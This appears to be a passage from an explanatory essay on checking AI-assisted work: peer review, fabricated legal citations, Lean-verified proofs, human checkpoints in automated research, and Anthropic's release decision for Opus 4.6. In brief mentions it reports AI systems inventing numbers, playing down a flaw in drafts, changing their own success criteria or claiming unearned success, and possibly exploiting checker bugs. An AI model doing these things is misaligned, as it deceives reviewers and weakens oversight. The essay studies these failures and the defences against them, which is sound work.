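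AI can also comment on reviews instead of writing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which reviewers made the first judgment, then a model commented on more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers were free to ignore the comments. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, which became longer, and that assessors who didn't know which were which found the revised reviews more informative.

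The AAAI conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in several stages, could run code to test calculations, and criticised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar each. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers.

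In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. People chose whether to respond, and the survey measured opinions of the reviews, not how many errors the reviews found.

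AAAI's labelled AI review gives area chairs an extra opinion whose source they know. When a reviewer secretly pastes in a model's answer, area chairs count it as an independent human judgment, and the paper has one fewer human reviewer than they think. A labelled AI review can still weaken the human reviews if reviewers read it first and then examine the paper less closely. At AAAI, 14% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 56% said it had not.

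## Signed court filings and orders containing invented citations

Lawyers who sign court filings have more at stake than conference reviewers, who are usually anonymous and lose little if they miss an invented reference. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing, and a judge can punish the signer if the filing has no basis. Opposing lawyers then look for mistakes, and the judge's staff can look up the cited cases. Invented citations have still got past these checks, and some have ended up in judges' orders.

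### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". By signing, the lawyer therefore promises that they have made a reasonable check, but doesn't guarantee that the paper is free of errors. A lawyer who looked up every case but misread one has probably complied. Filing without looking up any of the cases fails the inquiry requirement, even if every citation happens to be right.

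The penalty may be no heavier than needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position. A judge can order the signer to pay the other side's costs or impose a penalty that involves no money. Judges also have inherent power to punish misconduct. In the federal circuit that includes California, using that power requires bad faith or something close to it, such as recklessness with an improper purpose.

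The best-known AI case is *Mata v. Avianca*. As Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had kept defending the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

### One outline, two law firms

No lawyer intended to fabricate anything in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a dispute between a California policyholder and her insurer. The judge had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to decide which internal documents the insurer could keep confidential. In April 2025, Wilner asked both sides for short briefs on the question.

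Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. A senior lawyer at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he made an outline with the help of three AI tools, two of them built for legal research. He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. He later said he couldn't tell whether one of the tools or his own note-taking had introduced the errors.

An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He checked the cases he had found but assumed that somebody had already checked the senior lawyer's. A K&L Gates partner made general comments on the draft and presumed that Ellis George would check the citations before filing. The senior lawyer, who signed the brief and was the only one who knew that AI had supplied some of the citations, also relied on others and assumed that a check had taken place.

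K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using specialised AI tools until they had completed training. This safeguard only controlled how the firm's own lawyers used AI, so text from another firm's AI tools bypassed it.

Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up several of its authorities. He couldn't find one of the cases, and a quotation didn't appear in the decision it was attributed to. He emailed the lawyers, who replaced both references and refiled the brief about two hours later, explaining that the references had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen other AI errors remained. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident that there were no errors beyond those Wilner had found. Because Wilner hadn't been checking every citation, it would have been safer to treat the two errors as a sign of more.

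Wilner then demanded sworn explanations and a review of every citation. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and two of the cases did not exist. A lawyer who properly checked five of the 27 citations at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one bad one. If only one citation had been bad, the chance would have been 19%, so spot checks are much better at catching a brief with many bad citations than one with a single invented case.

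Wilner struck the briefs, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and denied Lacey's motion for the documents, though she was not at fault. He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because they had admitted their mistakes and apologised. Wilner wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

### A firm that told its lawyers to trust nothing

A year later, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm with an explicit rule about checking AI output, had a similar failure. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy court in Manhattan. Nine days later, the firm admitted in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations, or false material generated by a model, and attached a list of corrections (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Lawyers at an opposing firm had found the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law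 firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked whether they had. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the training's instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Firm policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Someone evidently did not, and Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review also missed the errors.

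The second failure may have happened because the reviewers relied on the firm's rule, or because the emergency motion left them too little time. The firm had formal sign-off that its lawyers had taken the training, but no comparable proof that anyone had looked up the cases.

### Court orders that skipped review

Judges' offices have their own layers of review, but in the summer of 2025 two federal judges issued decisions that hadn't been through them. On 30 June, Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, in an opinion that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations. On 20 July, Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that referred to allegations, parties and declarations that did not exist, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

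After questions from Senator Charles Grassley, both judges wrote to the courts' administrative office to explain what had happened. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. In both chambers, drafts normally went through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. Both judges said that an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake before that review.

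These are cases of bypass, because the reviewers never had the draft. The parties assumed they were reading a finished decision, but their lawyers were the first people to check it. In the CorMedix case, the lawyers wrote to the court 22 days after the decision. Neals withdrew it and in late August again declined to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

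Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and strengthened his review process. The written ban removes any doubt about the rule, but the intern had already broken the spoken one. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought a ban was the wrong response and that courts would gain more by learning to use the technology.

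Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printouts are a good check on invented cases, since those won't be in Westlaw. But they wouldn't have caught the invented parties and declarations in his order. Somebody would have had to compare the order with the case file to find those.

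Neither change is certain to keep a draft from bypassing review. A second clerk can't stop a mistaken upload unless whoever posts the order first confirms that the review is complete. The printouts could provide that confirmation if the person posting the order refused any draft without them.

### From a lawyer's filing into a court order

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia appeal court confirmed that two invented cases had passed from a lawyer's filing into a trial court's order. A man had divorced his wife after announcing the case in a published notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. She asked the court to reopen the divorce, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer cited the two cases in response, and the trial court relied on both in its order refusing her request.

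The order appears to have come from the husband's lawyer. Judges in many state courts commonly have lawyers prepare orders for them, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A judge who is supposed to check one side's argument may therefore sign an order that the same side wrote. Watkins made no finding about who or what had put the cases in the order, and could only speculate that the lawyer had used AI.

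The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer didn't respond to this and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request that the wife pay his legal fees. The appeal court threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed.

The husband also argued that the appeal court couldn't review the trial court's findings because the wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. In such cases, appeal courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law, which is a legal form of reliance. The presumption failed here only because the wife had noticed that both cases in the order were fake, and if she had missed them, the order might have stood.

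Re-entry occurs here when a judge adopts an invented case from a brief. The case was only one side's claim, but a later lawyer can now quote a genuine court order in its support. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber describes how false citations could spread in this way through court opinions and through brief banks, the collections of old filings that law firms reuse. Each reuse makes the error look more legitimate, until users can't distinguish it from real law. Haber contrasts this slow, unnoticed damage with the sudden accidents that safety researchers study.

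Haber proposes action at five stages:

- Prevention: reduce the flawed output that AI tools produce.
- Containment: intercept errors before a professional adopts them.
- Control: manage how AI output enters professional work.
- Mitigation: correct decisions that false material has already shaped.
- Resilience: adapt institutions as the risks change.

The Georgia ruling is an example of mitigation. Neals and Wingate also took their faulty decisions off the public docket, partly so that people without lawyers wouldn't cite them. Removing a decision makes its errors less likely to get into later filings, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to study what went wrong.

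The Georgia case proves that the first step of Haber's account can happen, but not that false precedents are spreading widely. Law has better defences than many fields because opponents have a reason to look up each other's cases, and standard citations identify exactly where to find them. However, an opinion that exposes invented cases can still spread them by putting their names into a genuine legal document. Legal databases also have to choose how to represent invented authorities, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

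### What a count of 2,334 cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve AI-fabricated material. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

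The total is still rising, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. This counts against Haber's claim, based on a news report from May 2025, that models invent more as they improve.

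Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if the figures cover the whole database. But the database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Some of the other 254 probably date from the last two weeks of that year, but the rest must be older cases that he added later, so the latest quarters are likely to grow too.

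A case reaches the database only if somebody notices the false material, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. The count is therefore a minimum, because it leaves out fakes that nobody caught or that a lawyer quietly withdrew. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, so the database can't show which country has the worst problem. Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

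Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeal court's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. These errors are harder to find than invented cases. A quick search can show that a case doesn't exist, but finding a false quotation requires reading a real case. If errors have shifted from invented cases to false quotations, the count of detected errors could fall faster than the actual number.

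*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, divides roughly 40 million US cases since January 2023 by more than 955 documented US incidents, which gives about one incident per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that this includes only the errors somebody caught. The 40 million cases also include many in which nobody used AI for legal research. If, for illustration, only 1% of the cases involved such research, the rate among them would be one in 410. If courts also caught only one incident in ten, it would be one in 41. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, which is a fair reading of the total but weak evidence about the risk in a brief that AI helped to research.

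### Does personal liability make people check?

The argument for liability is that lawyers will check citations if skipping the check costs more than doing it. Suppose verifying a brief like the one in *Lacey* takes $1,200 of a lawyer's time, and the penalty for a fake citation is the $31,100 the firms had to pay there. Considering money alone, the lawyer will check only if they think the chance of a penalty is above about 3.9%. Embarrassment and lost clients make being caught worse, so a lower chance may be enough. Wilner expected the risk of losing a client's motion or case over a false citation to deter lawyers.

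Courts have also imposed harsher penalties. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Some lawyers cite fake cases again after being caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. After the other side exposed them, he added more, and the papers ended up with 23 fake citations. These lawyers knew that someone was checking, but such cases can't show how often deterrence fails, because lawyers who check their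 citations for fear of a penalty don't appear in the news.

The growth in cases up to early 2026 is also weak evidence that penalties don't deter lawyers, because AI use was growing too. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while penalties halved the share with fake citations, the number of bad filings would still rise by 50%. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The survey doesn't measure how many filings AI helped to write, so it doesn't show how much of the growth in cases came from wider AI use.

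The fall in new cases during 2026 is also weak evidence for deterrence, because models improved while penalties grew. Charlotin's database could help separate these explanations because it records who filed the false material. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who can face court penalties but have no licence or professional reputation to lose. If penalties on lawyers caused the fall, lawyers' cases should have fallen more than those of people representing themselves, whereas better models should have reduced both. However, lawyers may have switched to better tools sooner, which could also explain a larger fall in their cases. The database also contains mistakes. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, examined 117 US cases labelled as involving lawyers or their staff and found that two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

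The *Lacey* case suggests why the threat of a penalty often isn't enough. The lawyers all thought somebody else had checked the citations, so a larger fine would have made little difference. The senior lawyer had even read his state bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to check its output. Wilner's order for a sworn statement about every citation did make the lawyers check. Within three days, three lawyers had gone through the brief, and all three reported a second nonexistent case that Wilner had not mentioned. By then a penalty was a real prospect, so the wording of the order doesn't fully explain why they checked.

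One US state has also changed its court rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This requirement specifies which facts the signer has to check, unlike Rule 11's general promise of a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer can still sign without checking, but can no longer claim to have misunderstood what the signature covered. The verification doesn't cover whether a real and accurately cited case supports the argument, so the opposing lawyers and the judge still have to read the case.

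## Machine checks and human decision points in AI-produced research

In mathematics, unlike in law, software can check whether an argument holds if someone writes it in a formal language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function and limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof's source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but no paper to referee.

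### What Lean checks and what people must confirm

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

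The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody would notice this slip because no proof of the statement would pass. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. For instance, if the statement includes a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem applies to no numbers, and the kernel will accept a very short proof.

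People also have to confirm that nobody added an unwanted assumption. Lean lets users declare new axioms and write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends choosing the checks according to whether the proof comes from yourself, from someone you trust or from someone trying to trick you. It is prudent to check AI-written proofs as if they came from someone trying to trick you.

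The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds, which they took from the Xena post:

- The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools found that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
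- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The first ground is unusually strong here. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Alpöge and Claude had to prove a statement that others had written. One of the tools used for the third ground was Comparator. The user gives it a file with the bare statement, a file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, a site for Lean packages.

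Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. The Lean communities had certified only the Riemann hypothesis, while Rubinstein's check also covered a generalisation that Alpöge's code proves. Rubinstein published the scripts and a log of the problems encountered, so anyone can repeat the check. When a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, Rubinstein checked that too, and six kernels accepted it.

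Rubinstein ran the first check with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped both find and check the proof. The kernels determine whether the proof is valid, and Claude only operated them, so this overlap matters much less than it would in peer review, where it would be a serious shared cause of error. Claude could have set up a run wrongly or misreported it, but other people's runs, including Andrew Sutherland's at MIT, gave the same result.

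A machine check can also delay the release of a result. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released three results on fluid equations with Lean-verified proofs. He withheld a fourth because its verification hadn't finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### Why a kernel and a human reader seldom miss the same error

A referee may skip a step that looks routine, trust a famous author or lose concentration on page 200. A kernel checks every step, regardless of the author or the prose. But it can't detect that a paper proves something other than what its title promises, which a referee will quickly notice. The two checks tend to miss different errors, as the code readers and testers did in the railway experiment, so using both helps more than adding a second referee or kernel.

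Kernels do have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number found in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has seen no system do this without being asked. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug, but Knight and Leveson's 27 programs show that separately written programs can share bugs. A better safeguard is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that a checker can't accept a false proof. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's, each have such a proof.

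All these checkers still rely on the same formal statement. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, every kernel would accept a proof about the wrong function, and only experts who read the definition could catch the error. For the Riemann hypothesis, those experts had little to read beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced it had formalised, is much harder to audit because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post says that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions, and that the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is some evidence, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so unprovable, but experts still need to read the definitions.

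### What a passed check certifies

In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. A reader who skipped the proof in such a paper because it came with Lean code would be relying on a main theorem that Lean had not checked.

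Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, the formal proof may differ from the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could conclude that the original argument was correct.

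Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. The researchers don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. The Lean code establishes the final theorem, but a referee still needs to check the paper's own lemmas, which other mathematicians may want to reuse.

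Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because it had no paper to differ from, but it left mathematicians with a theorem they could trust before they understood it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Lean's check of the proof doesn't cover the guide, so people will have to check it separately.

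### One claim with two readings

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes between the claim an author states, the artefact, which is the file the software runs, and the verdict the software reports. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it can't show that the artefact expresses the claim. The same limit applies outside mathematics. A statistics package will correctly analyse the table of nurse-visit data it is given, even if some admissions appear in it twice.

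The framework has four human decision points. Before the run, a person states the claims and what would count as success. The system then freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, so the AI can't quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted each claim. An audit then compares the artefacts with the claims, and the person decides what to do about each mismatch. Finally, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and corrects the paper.

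One demonstration tested the claim that the largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The slope is (1 − x)e⁻ˣ, which is positive before x = 1 and negative after it, so the maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is therefore false if 0.37 is meant as an exact value and true if it is rounded to two decimals. The system tested both readings instead of picking the one that would pass. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a program for symbolic mathematics, refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. A third program, MATLAB, found the value at x = 1 but couldn't prove that it was the maximum. Only the author can say which reading was meant, and a later proof that used 0.37 as the exact maximum would contain an error.

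The demonstration covered two short claims and stopped before the audit, so it can't show how many mismatches the framework would find or how long it would take. One AI system wrote the input for all three programs and could have misread a claim the same way each time. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that agreement between tools is never evidence that the tools tested the right claim.

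### Human decision points in 280 research runs

Most research has no formal proof to check. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines whether human decision points make AI-run social science more reliable. AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose research questions, analysed data and drafted papers using four datasets, including a British health database and Qing dynasty population registers.

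The main experiment had 200 runs. In half of them, the model also wrote the code for preparing and analysing the data, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the other half, fixed code did this, and a person had to approve the research question, then the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and finally publication. Three experts judged every run by majority vote, without being told which version had produced it.

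| Share of runs | Fixed code and human approval | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Question not feasible with the data | 17% | 63% |
| Causal strategy not credible | 35% | 69% |
| Results, text or references inconsistent | 22% | 71% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

Failures fell from 72% to 16%, but in the last row Zhu and colleagues counted a run as contained, not as a failure, if a person refused publication because of a flaw. This probably explains why only 16% of the runs with human approval counted as failures even though 35% lacked a credible causal strategy. The share of runs without such a strategy fell by about half, while the share counted as failures fell by more than three-quarters.

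Counting stopped runs this way makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from readers. In one run, the model tried to measure a Chinese health insurance scheme's effect on inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The fixed code showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which undermines the comparison. The model's early drafts played this down, but the person at the last decision point refused to approve the paper.

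However, a person who stopped every run would have a failure rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many runs people stopped or how many of those were sound, and a reader needs both numbers to judge the decision points. If people stopped 19 of the 100 runs, the 16 failures were 20% of the papers that got through. If they stopped 50, the failures were 32%. The rule also weakens the blinding, because the experts assessed the approval decisions too, and only one version of the system had approval decisions.

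The main comparison changed the code and the human role together, so Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 trials to separate their effects. Of the 20 runs in each condition, 4 failed with both fixed code and human approval, 7 with fixed code alone, 9 with human approval alone, and 14 with neither. Adding human approval to fixed code meant three fewer failures, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time even if approval did nothing. Overall, fixed code cut failures from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40, and human approval cut them from 21 to 13. The evidence that fixed code reduces failures is stronger than the evidence that human approval does, although the paper's title credits human oversight and the counting rule favours it.

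It isn't clear why fixed code helped so much, since only one of the 72 failures in the automatic version was mainly a data-processing error. Perhaps it helped keep the text consistent with the results. Mismatches between the two were the main fault in 18 failures without the safeguards and in only three with them.

### Checking papers against code and logs

The person who stopped the insurance study could see the output of the analysis. Reviewers who see only the manuscript are at a large disadvantage. Liu and colleagues cite an audit by Luo and colleagues (2026) of two automated research systems, which included building a set of test cases for finding hidden faults. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time with files from the research process, such as code and logs. If half the test cases were faulty, random guessing would have been right 50% of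 the time, so the manuscripts alone would have been almost useless for finding faults.

The difference arises because some faults appear in the logs and code but not in the paper. If a system runs an experiment ten times and reports only the best result, the logs contain all ten runs. If it lets test data leak into the training data, the code shows where the data came from. Even with these files, the auditors were wrong in nearly one case in five.

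Software can catch some faults without an expert's help. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, a system called AI Scientist proposed twelve experiments, five of which failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. A program that compared each number in the text with the output files could have caught many of these errors before anyone read the manuscripts.

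Logs are only useful if the system under audit can't slant them in its own favor. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an automated research system meant to prevent this. They note that an agent may change its own success criteria or claim success on incomplete results, and that this is hard to detect later if the agent also writes the report. In FARS, a separate program gives the agent one task at a time and records its progress, a second agent reviews each plan, and fixed checks test whether the output is complete, though complete output can still be wrong. FARS produced 166 papers. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of them and still found integrity problems, narrow experiments and weak methods.

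### Author videos at STOC 2027

Neither a kernel nor a log shows whether the people named on a paper understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now makes that understanding a condition of submission. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

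This is a form of named attestation, but the signer has to demonstrate something as well as promise it. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) had made a related proposal in August that authors declare, if AI was a paper's main contributor, that they understood the paper well enough to present it and answer questions. Feige also wanted submissions to be named so that authors could be held to their declarations.

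Answering questions is a harder test of an author's understanding than recording a video. An author can rehearse an AI-written script, but someone who has only memorised the argument will soon struggle when asked why a lemma needs a certain condition. A video still demands more than ticking a box, and it takes an author time that AI can't easily save, which may discourage mass submission. Making names public puts authors' reputations at stake, though it could also lead reviewers to favour well-known authors.

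STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions, so the rules didn't stop the growth. If each video lasted 15 minutes, watching them all would take more than 400 hours. A committee without that much time may watch only the videos for papers it is inclined to accept. That would still be useful, because those authors will have to explain their papers to others.

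### Twice as many code changes

Software companies face the same growth in work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

The unchanged share of reverted changes is encouraging, because it would probably have risen if reviewers had started approving broken code without reading it. But since there were twice as many changes, the number reverted still doubled. The order also gave developers a reason to split one change into two, so the work of reviewing may not have doubled along with the number of pull requests.

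A stable share of reverted changes doesn't prove that reviewers are keeping up, because a firm reverts only the faulty changes that somebody notices. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of 1,000 changes are faulty and the firm finds and reverts 40% of those. It reverts 20 changes, or 2%, and 30 faulty ones remain. If output doubles, the faulty share rises to 8% and the firm finds only a quarter of the faults, it reverts 40 of 2,000 changes, which is still 2%, but 120 faulty ones remain. A better test would be to plant known faults and count how many of them reviewers catch.

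Faults are also often noticed sooner in code than in research, because a bad change can break something for users within days, while a flawed paper may do no visible harm for years. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes that researchers record how deeply they checked a claim. The scale runs from noting that a paper is relevant, through checking one step and running the code, to repeating the study with new data. A software firm could keep the same kind of record for approvals. If reviewers went from running the code to mostly reading it, the firm would see the change in the record before the resulting faults appeared.

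## How an AI company decides to release a model

AI companies also use AI to build and test their next models, so a decision to release one is AI-assisted work. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good example because the company's test results and an outside review of its reasoning are public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a public document on the model's abilities and risks, describes the layers of oversight. Specialist teams inside the company tested the model and wrote a report, which another internal team reviewed and criticised. The report and the criticism went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decided what level of safeguards the model needed. Outside bodies also tested the model, including the UK AI Security Institute and a US government centre, which had one week to do so.

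The two officers act under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling the risks of more capable models. Their approval is a named attestation, but it differs from a lawyer's signature on a court filing because Anthropic writes the policy and can change it, and no judge decides whether the officers applied it correctly.

### Tests the model had outgrown

The officers had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. A model with that ability might speed up AI development too much for the company's risk assessment methods to keep up. At this threshold, the policy required strong security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from models that pursue unintended goals.

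The automated tests could rule the ability out but not confirm it. A model that fails at small research tasks can't do a researcher's job, while one that succeeds may still lack the judgment to run a project for weeks. These were some of the results:

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100× (300× is about 40 hours of expert work) | 190× with the standard setup, 427× with an experimental one |
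| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Fix difficult bugs in real software | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 |

Opus 4.6 missed the last three thresholds. It narrowly failed the bug-fixing test, which was meant to detect an earlier stage of ability than doing the researcher's job, yet it passed harder tests. Anthropic decided that the tests of research ability were too close to their limits to rule anything out, and said it would probably stop using them. It could have used the failures to argue that the model was below the threshold.

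Anthropic also sets the thresholds itself, and it had changed one of them. In a trial, experts planned difficult virology work with the model's help, and graders counted the critical errors in their plans. Fewer errors meant the model was more capable and therefore more worrying. Anthropic had earlier treated an average below 4.5 errors out of 18 as an important signal, but after further analysis and expert advice it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. The experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, above both thresholds, so the change did not affect this release.

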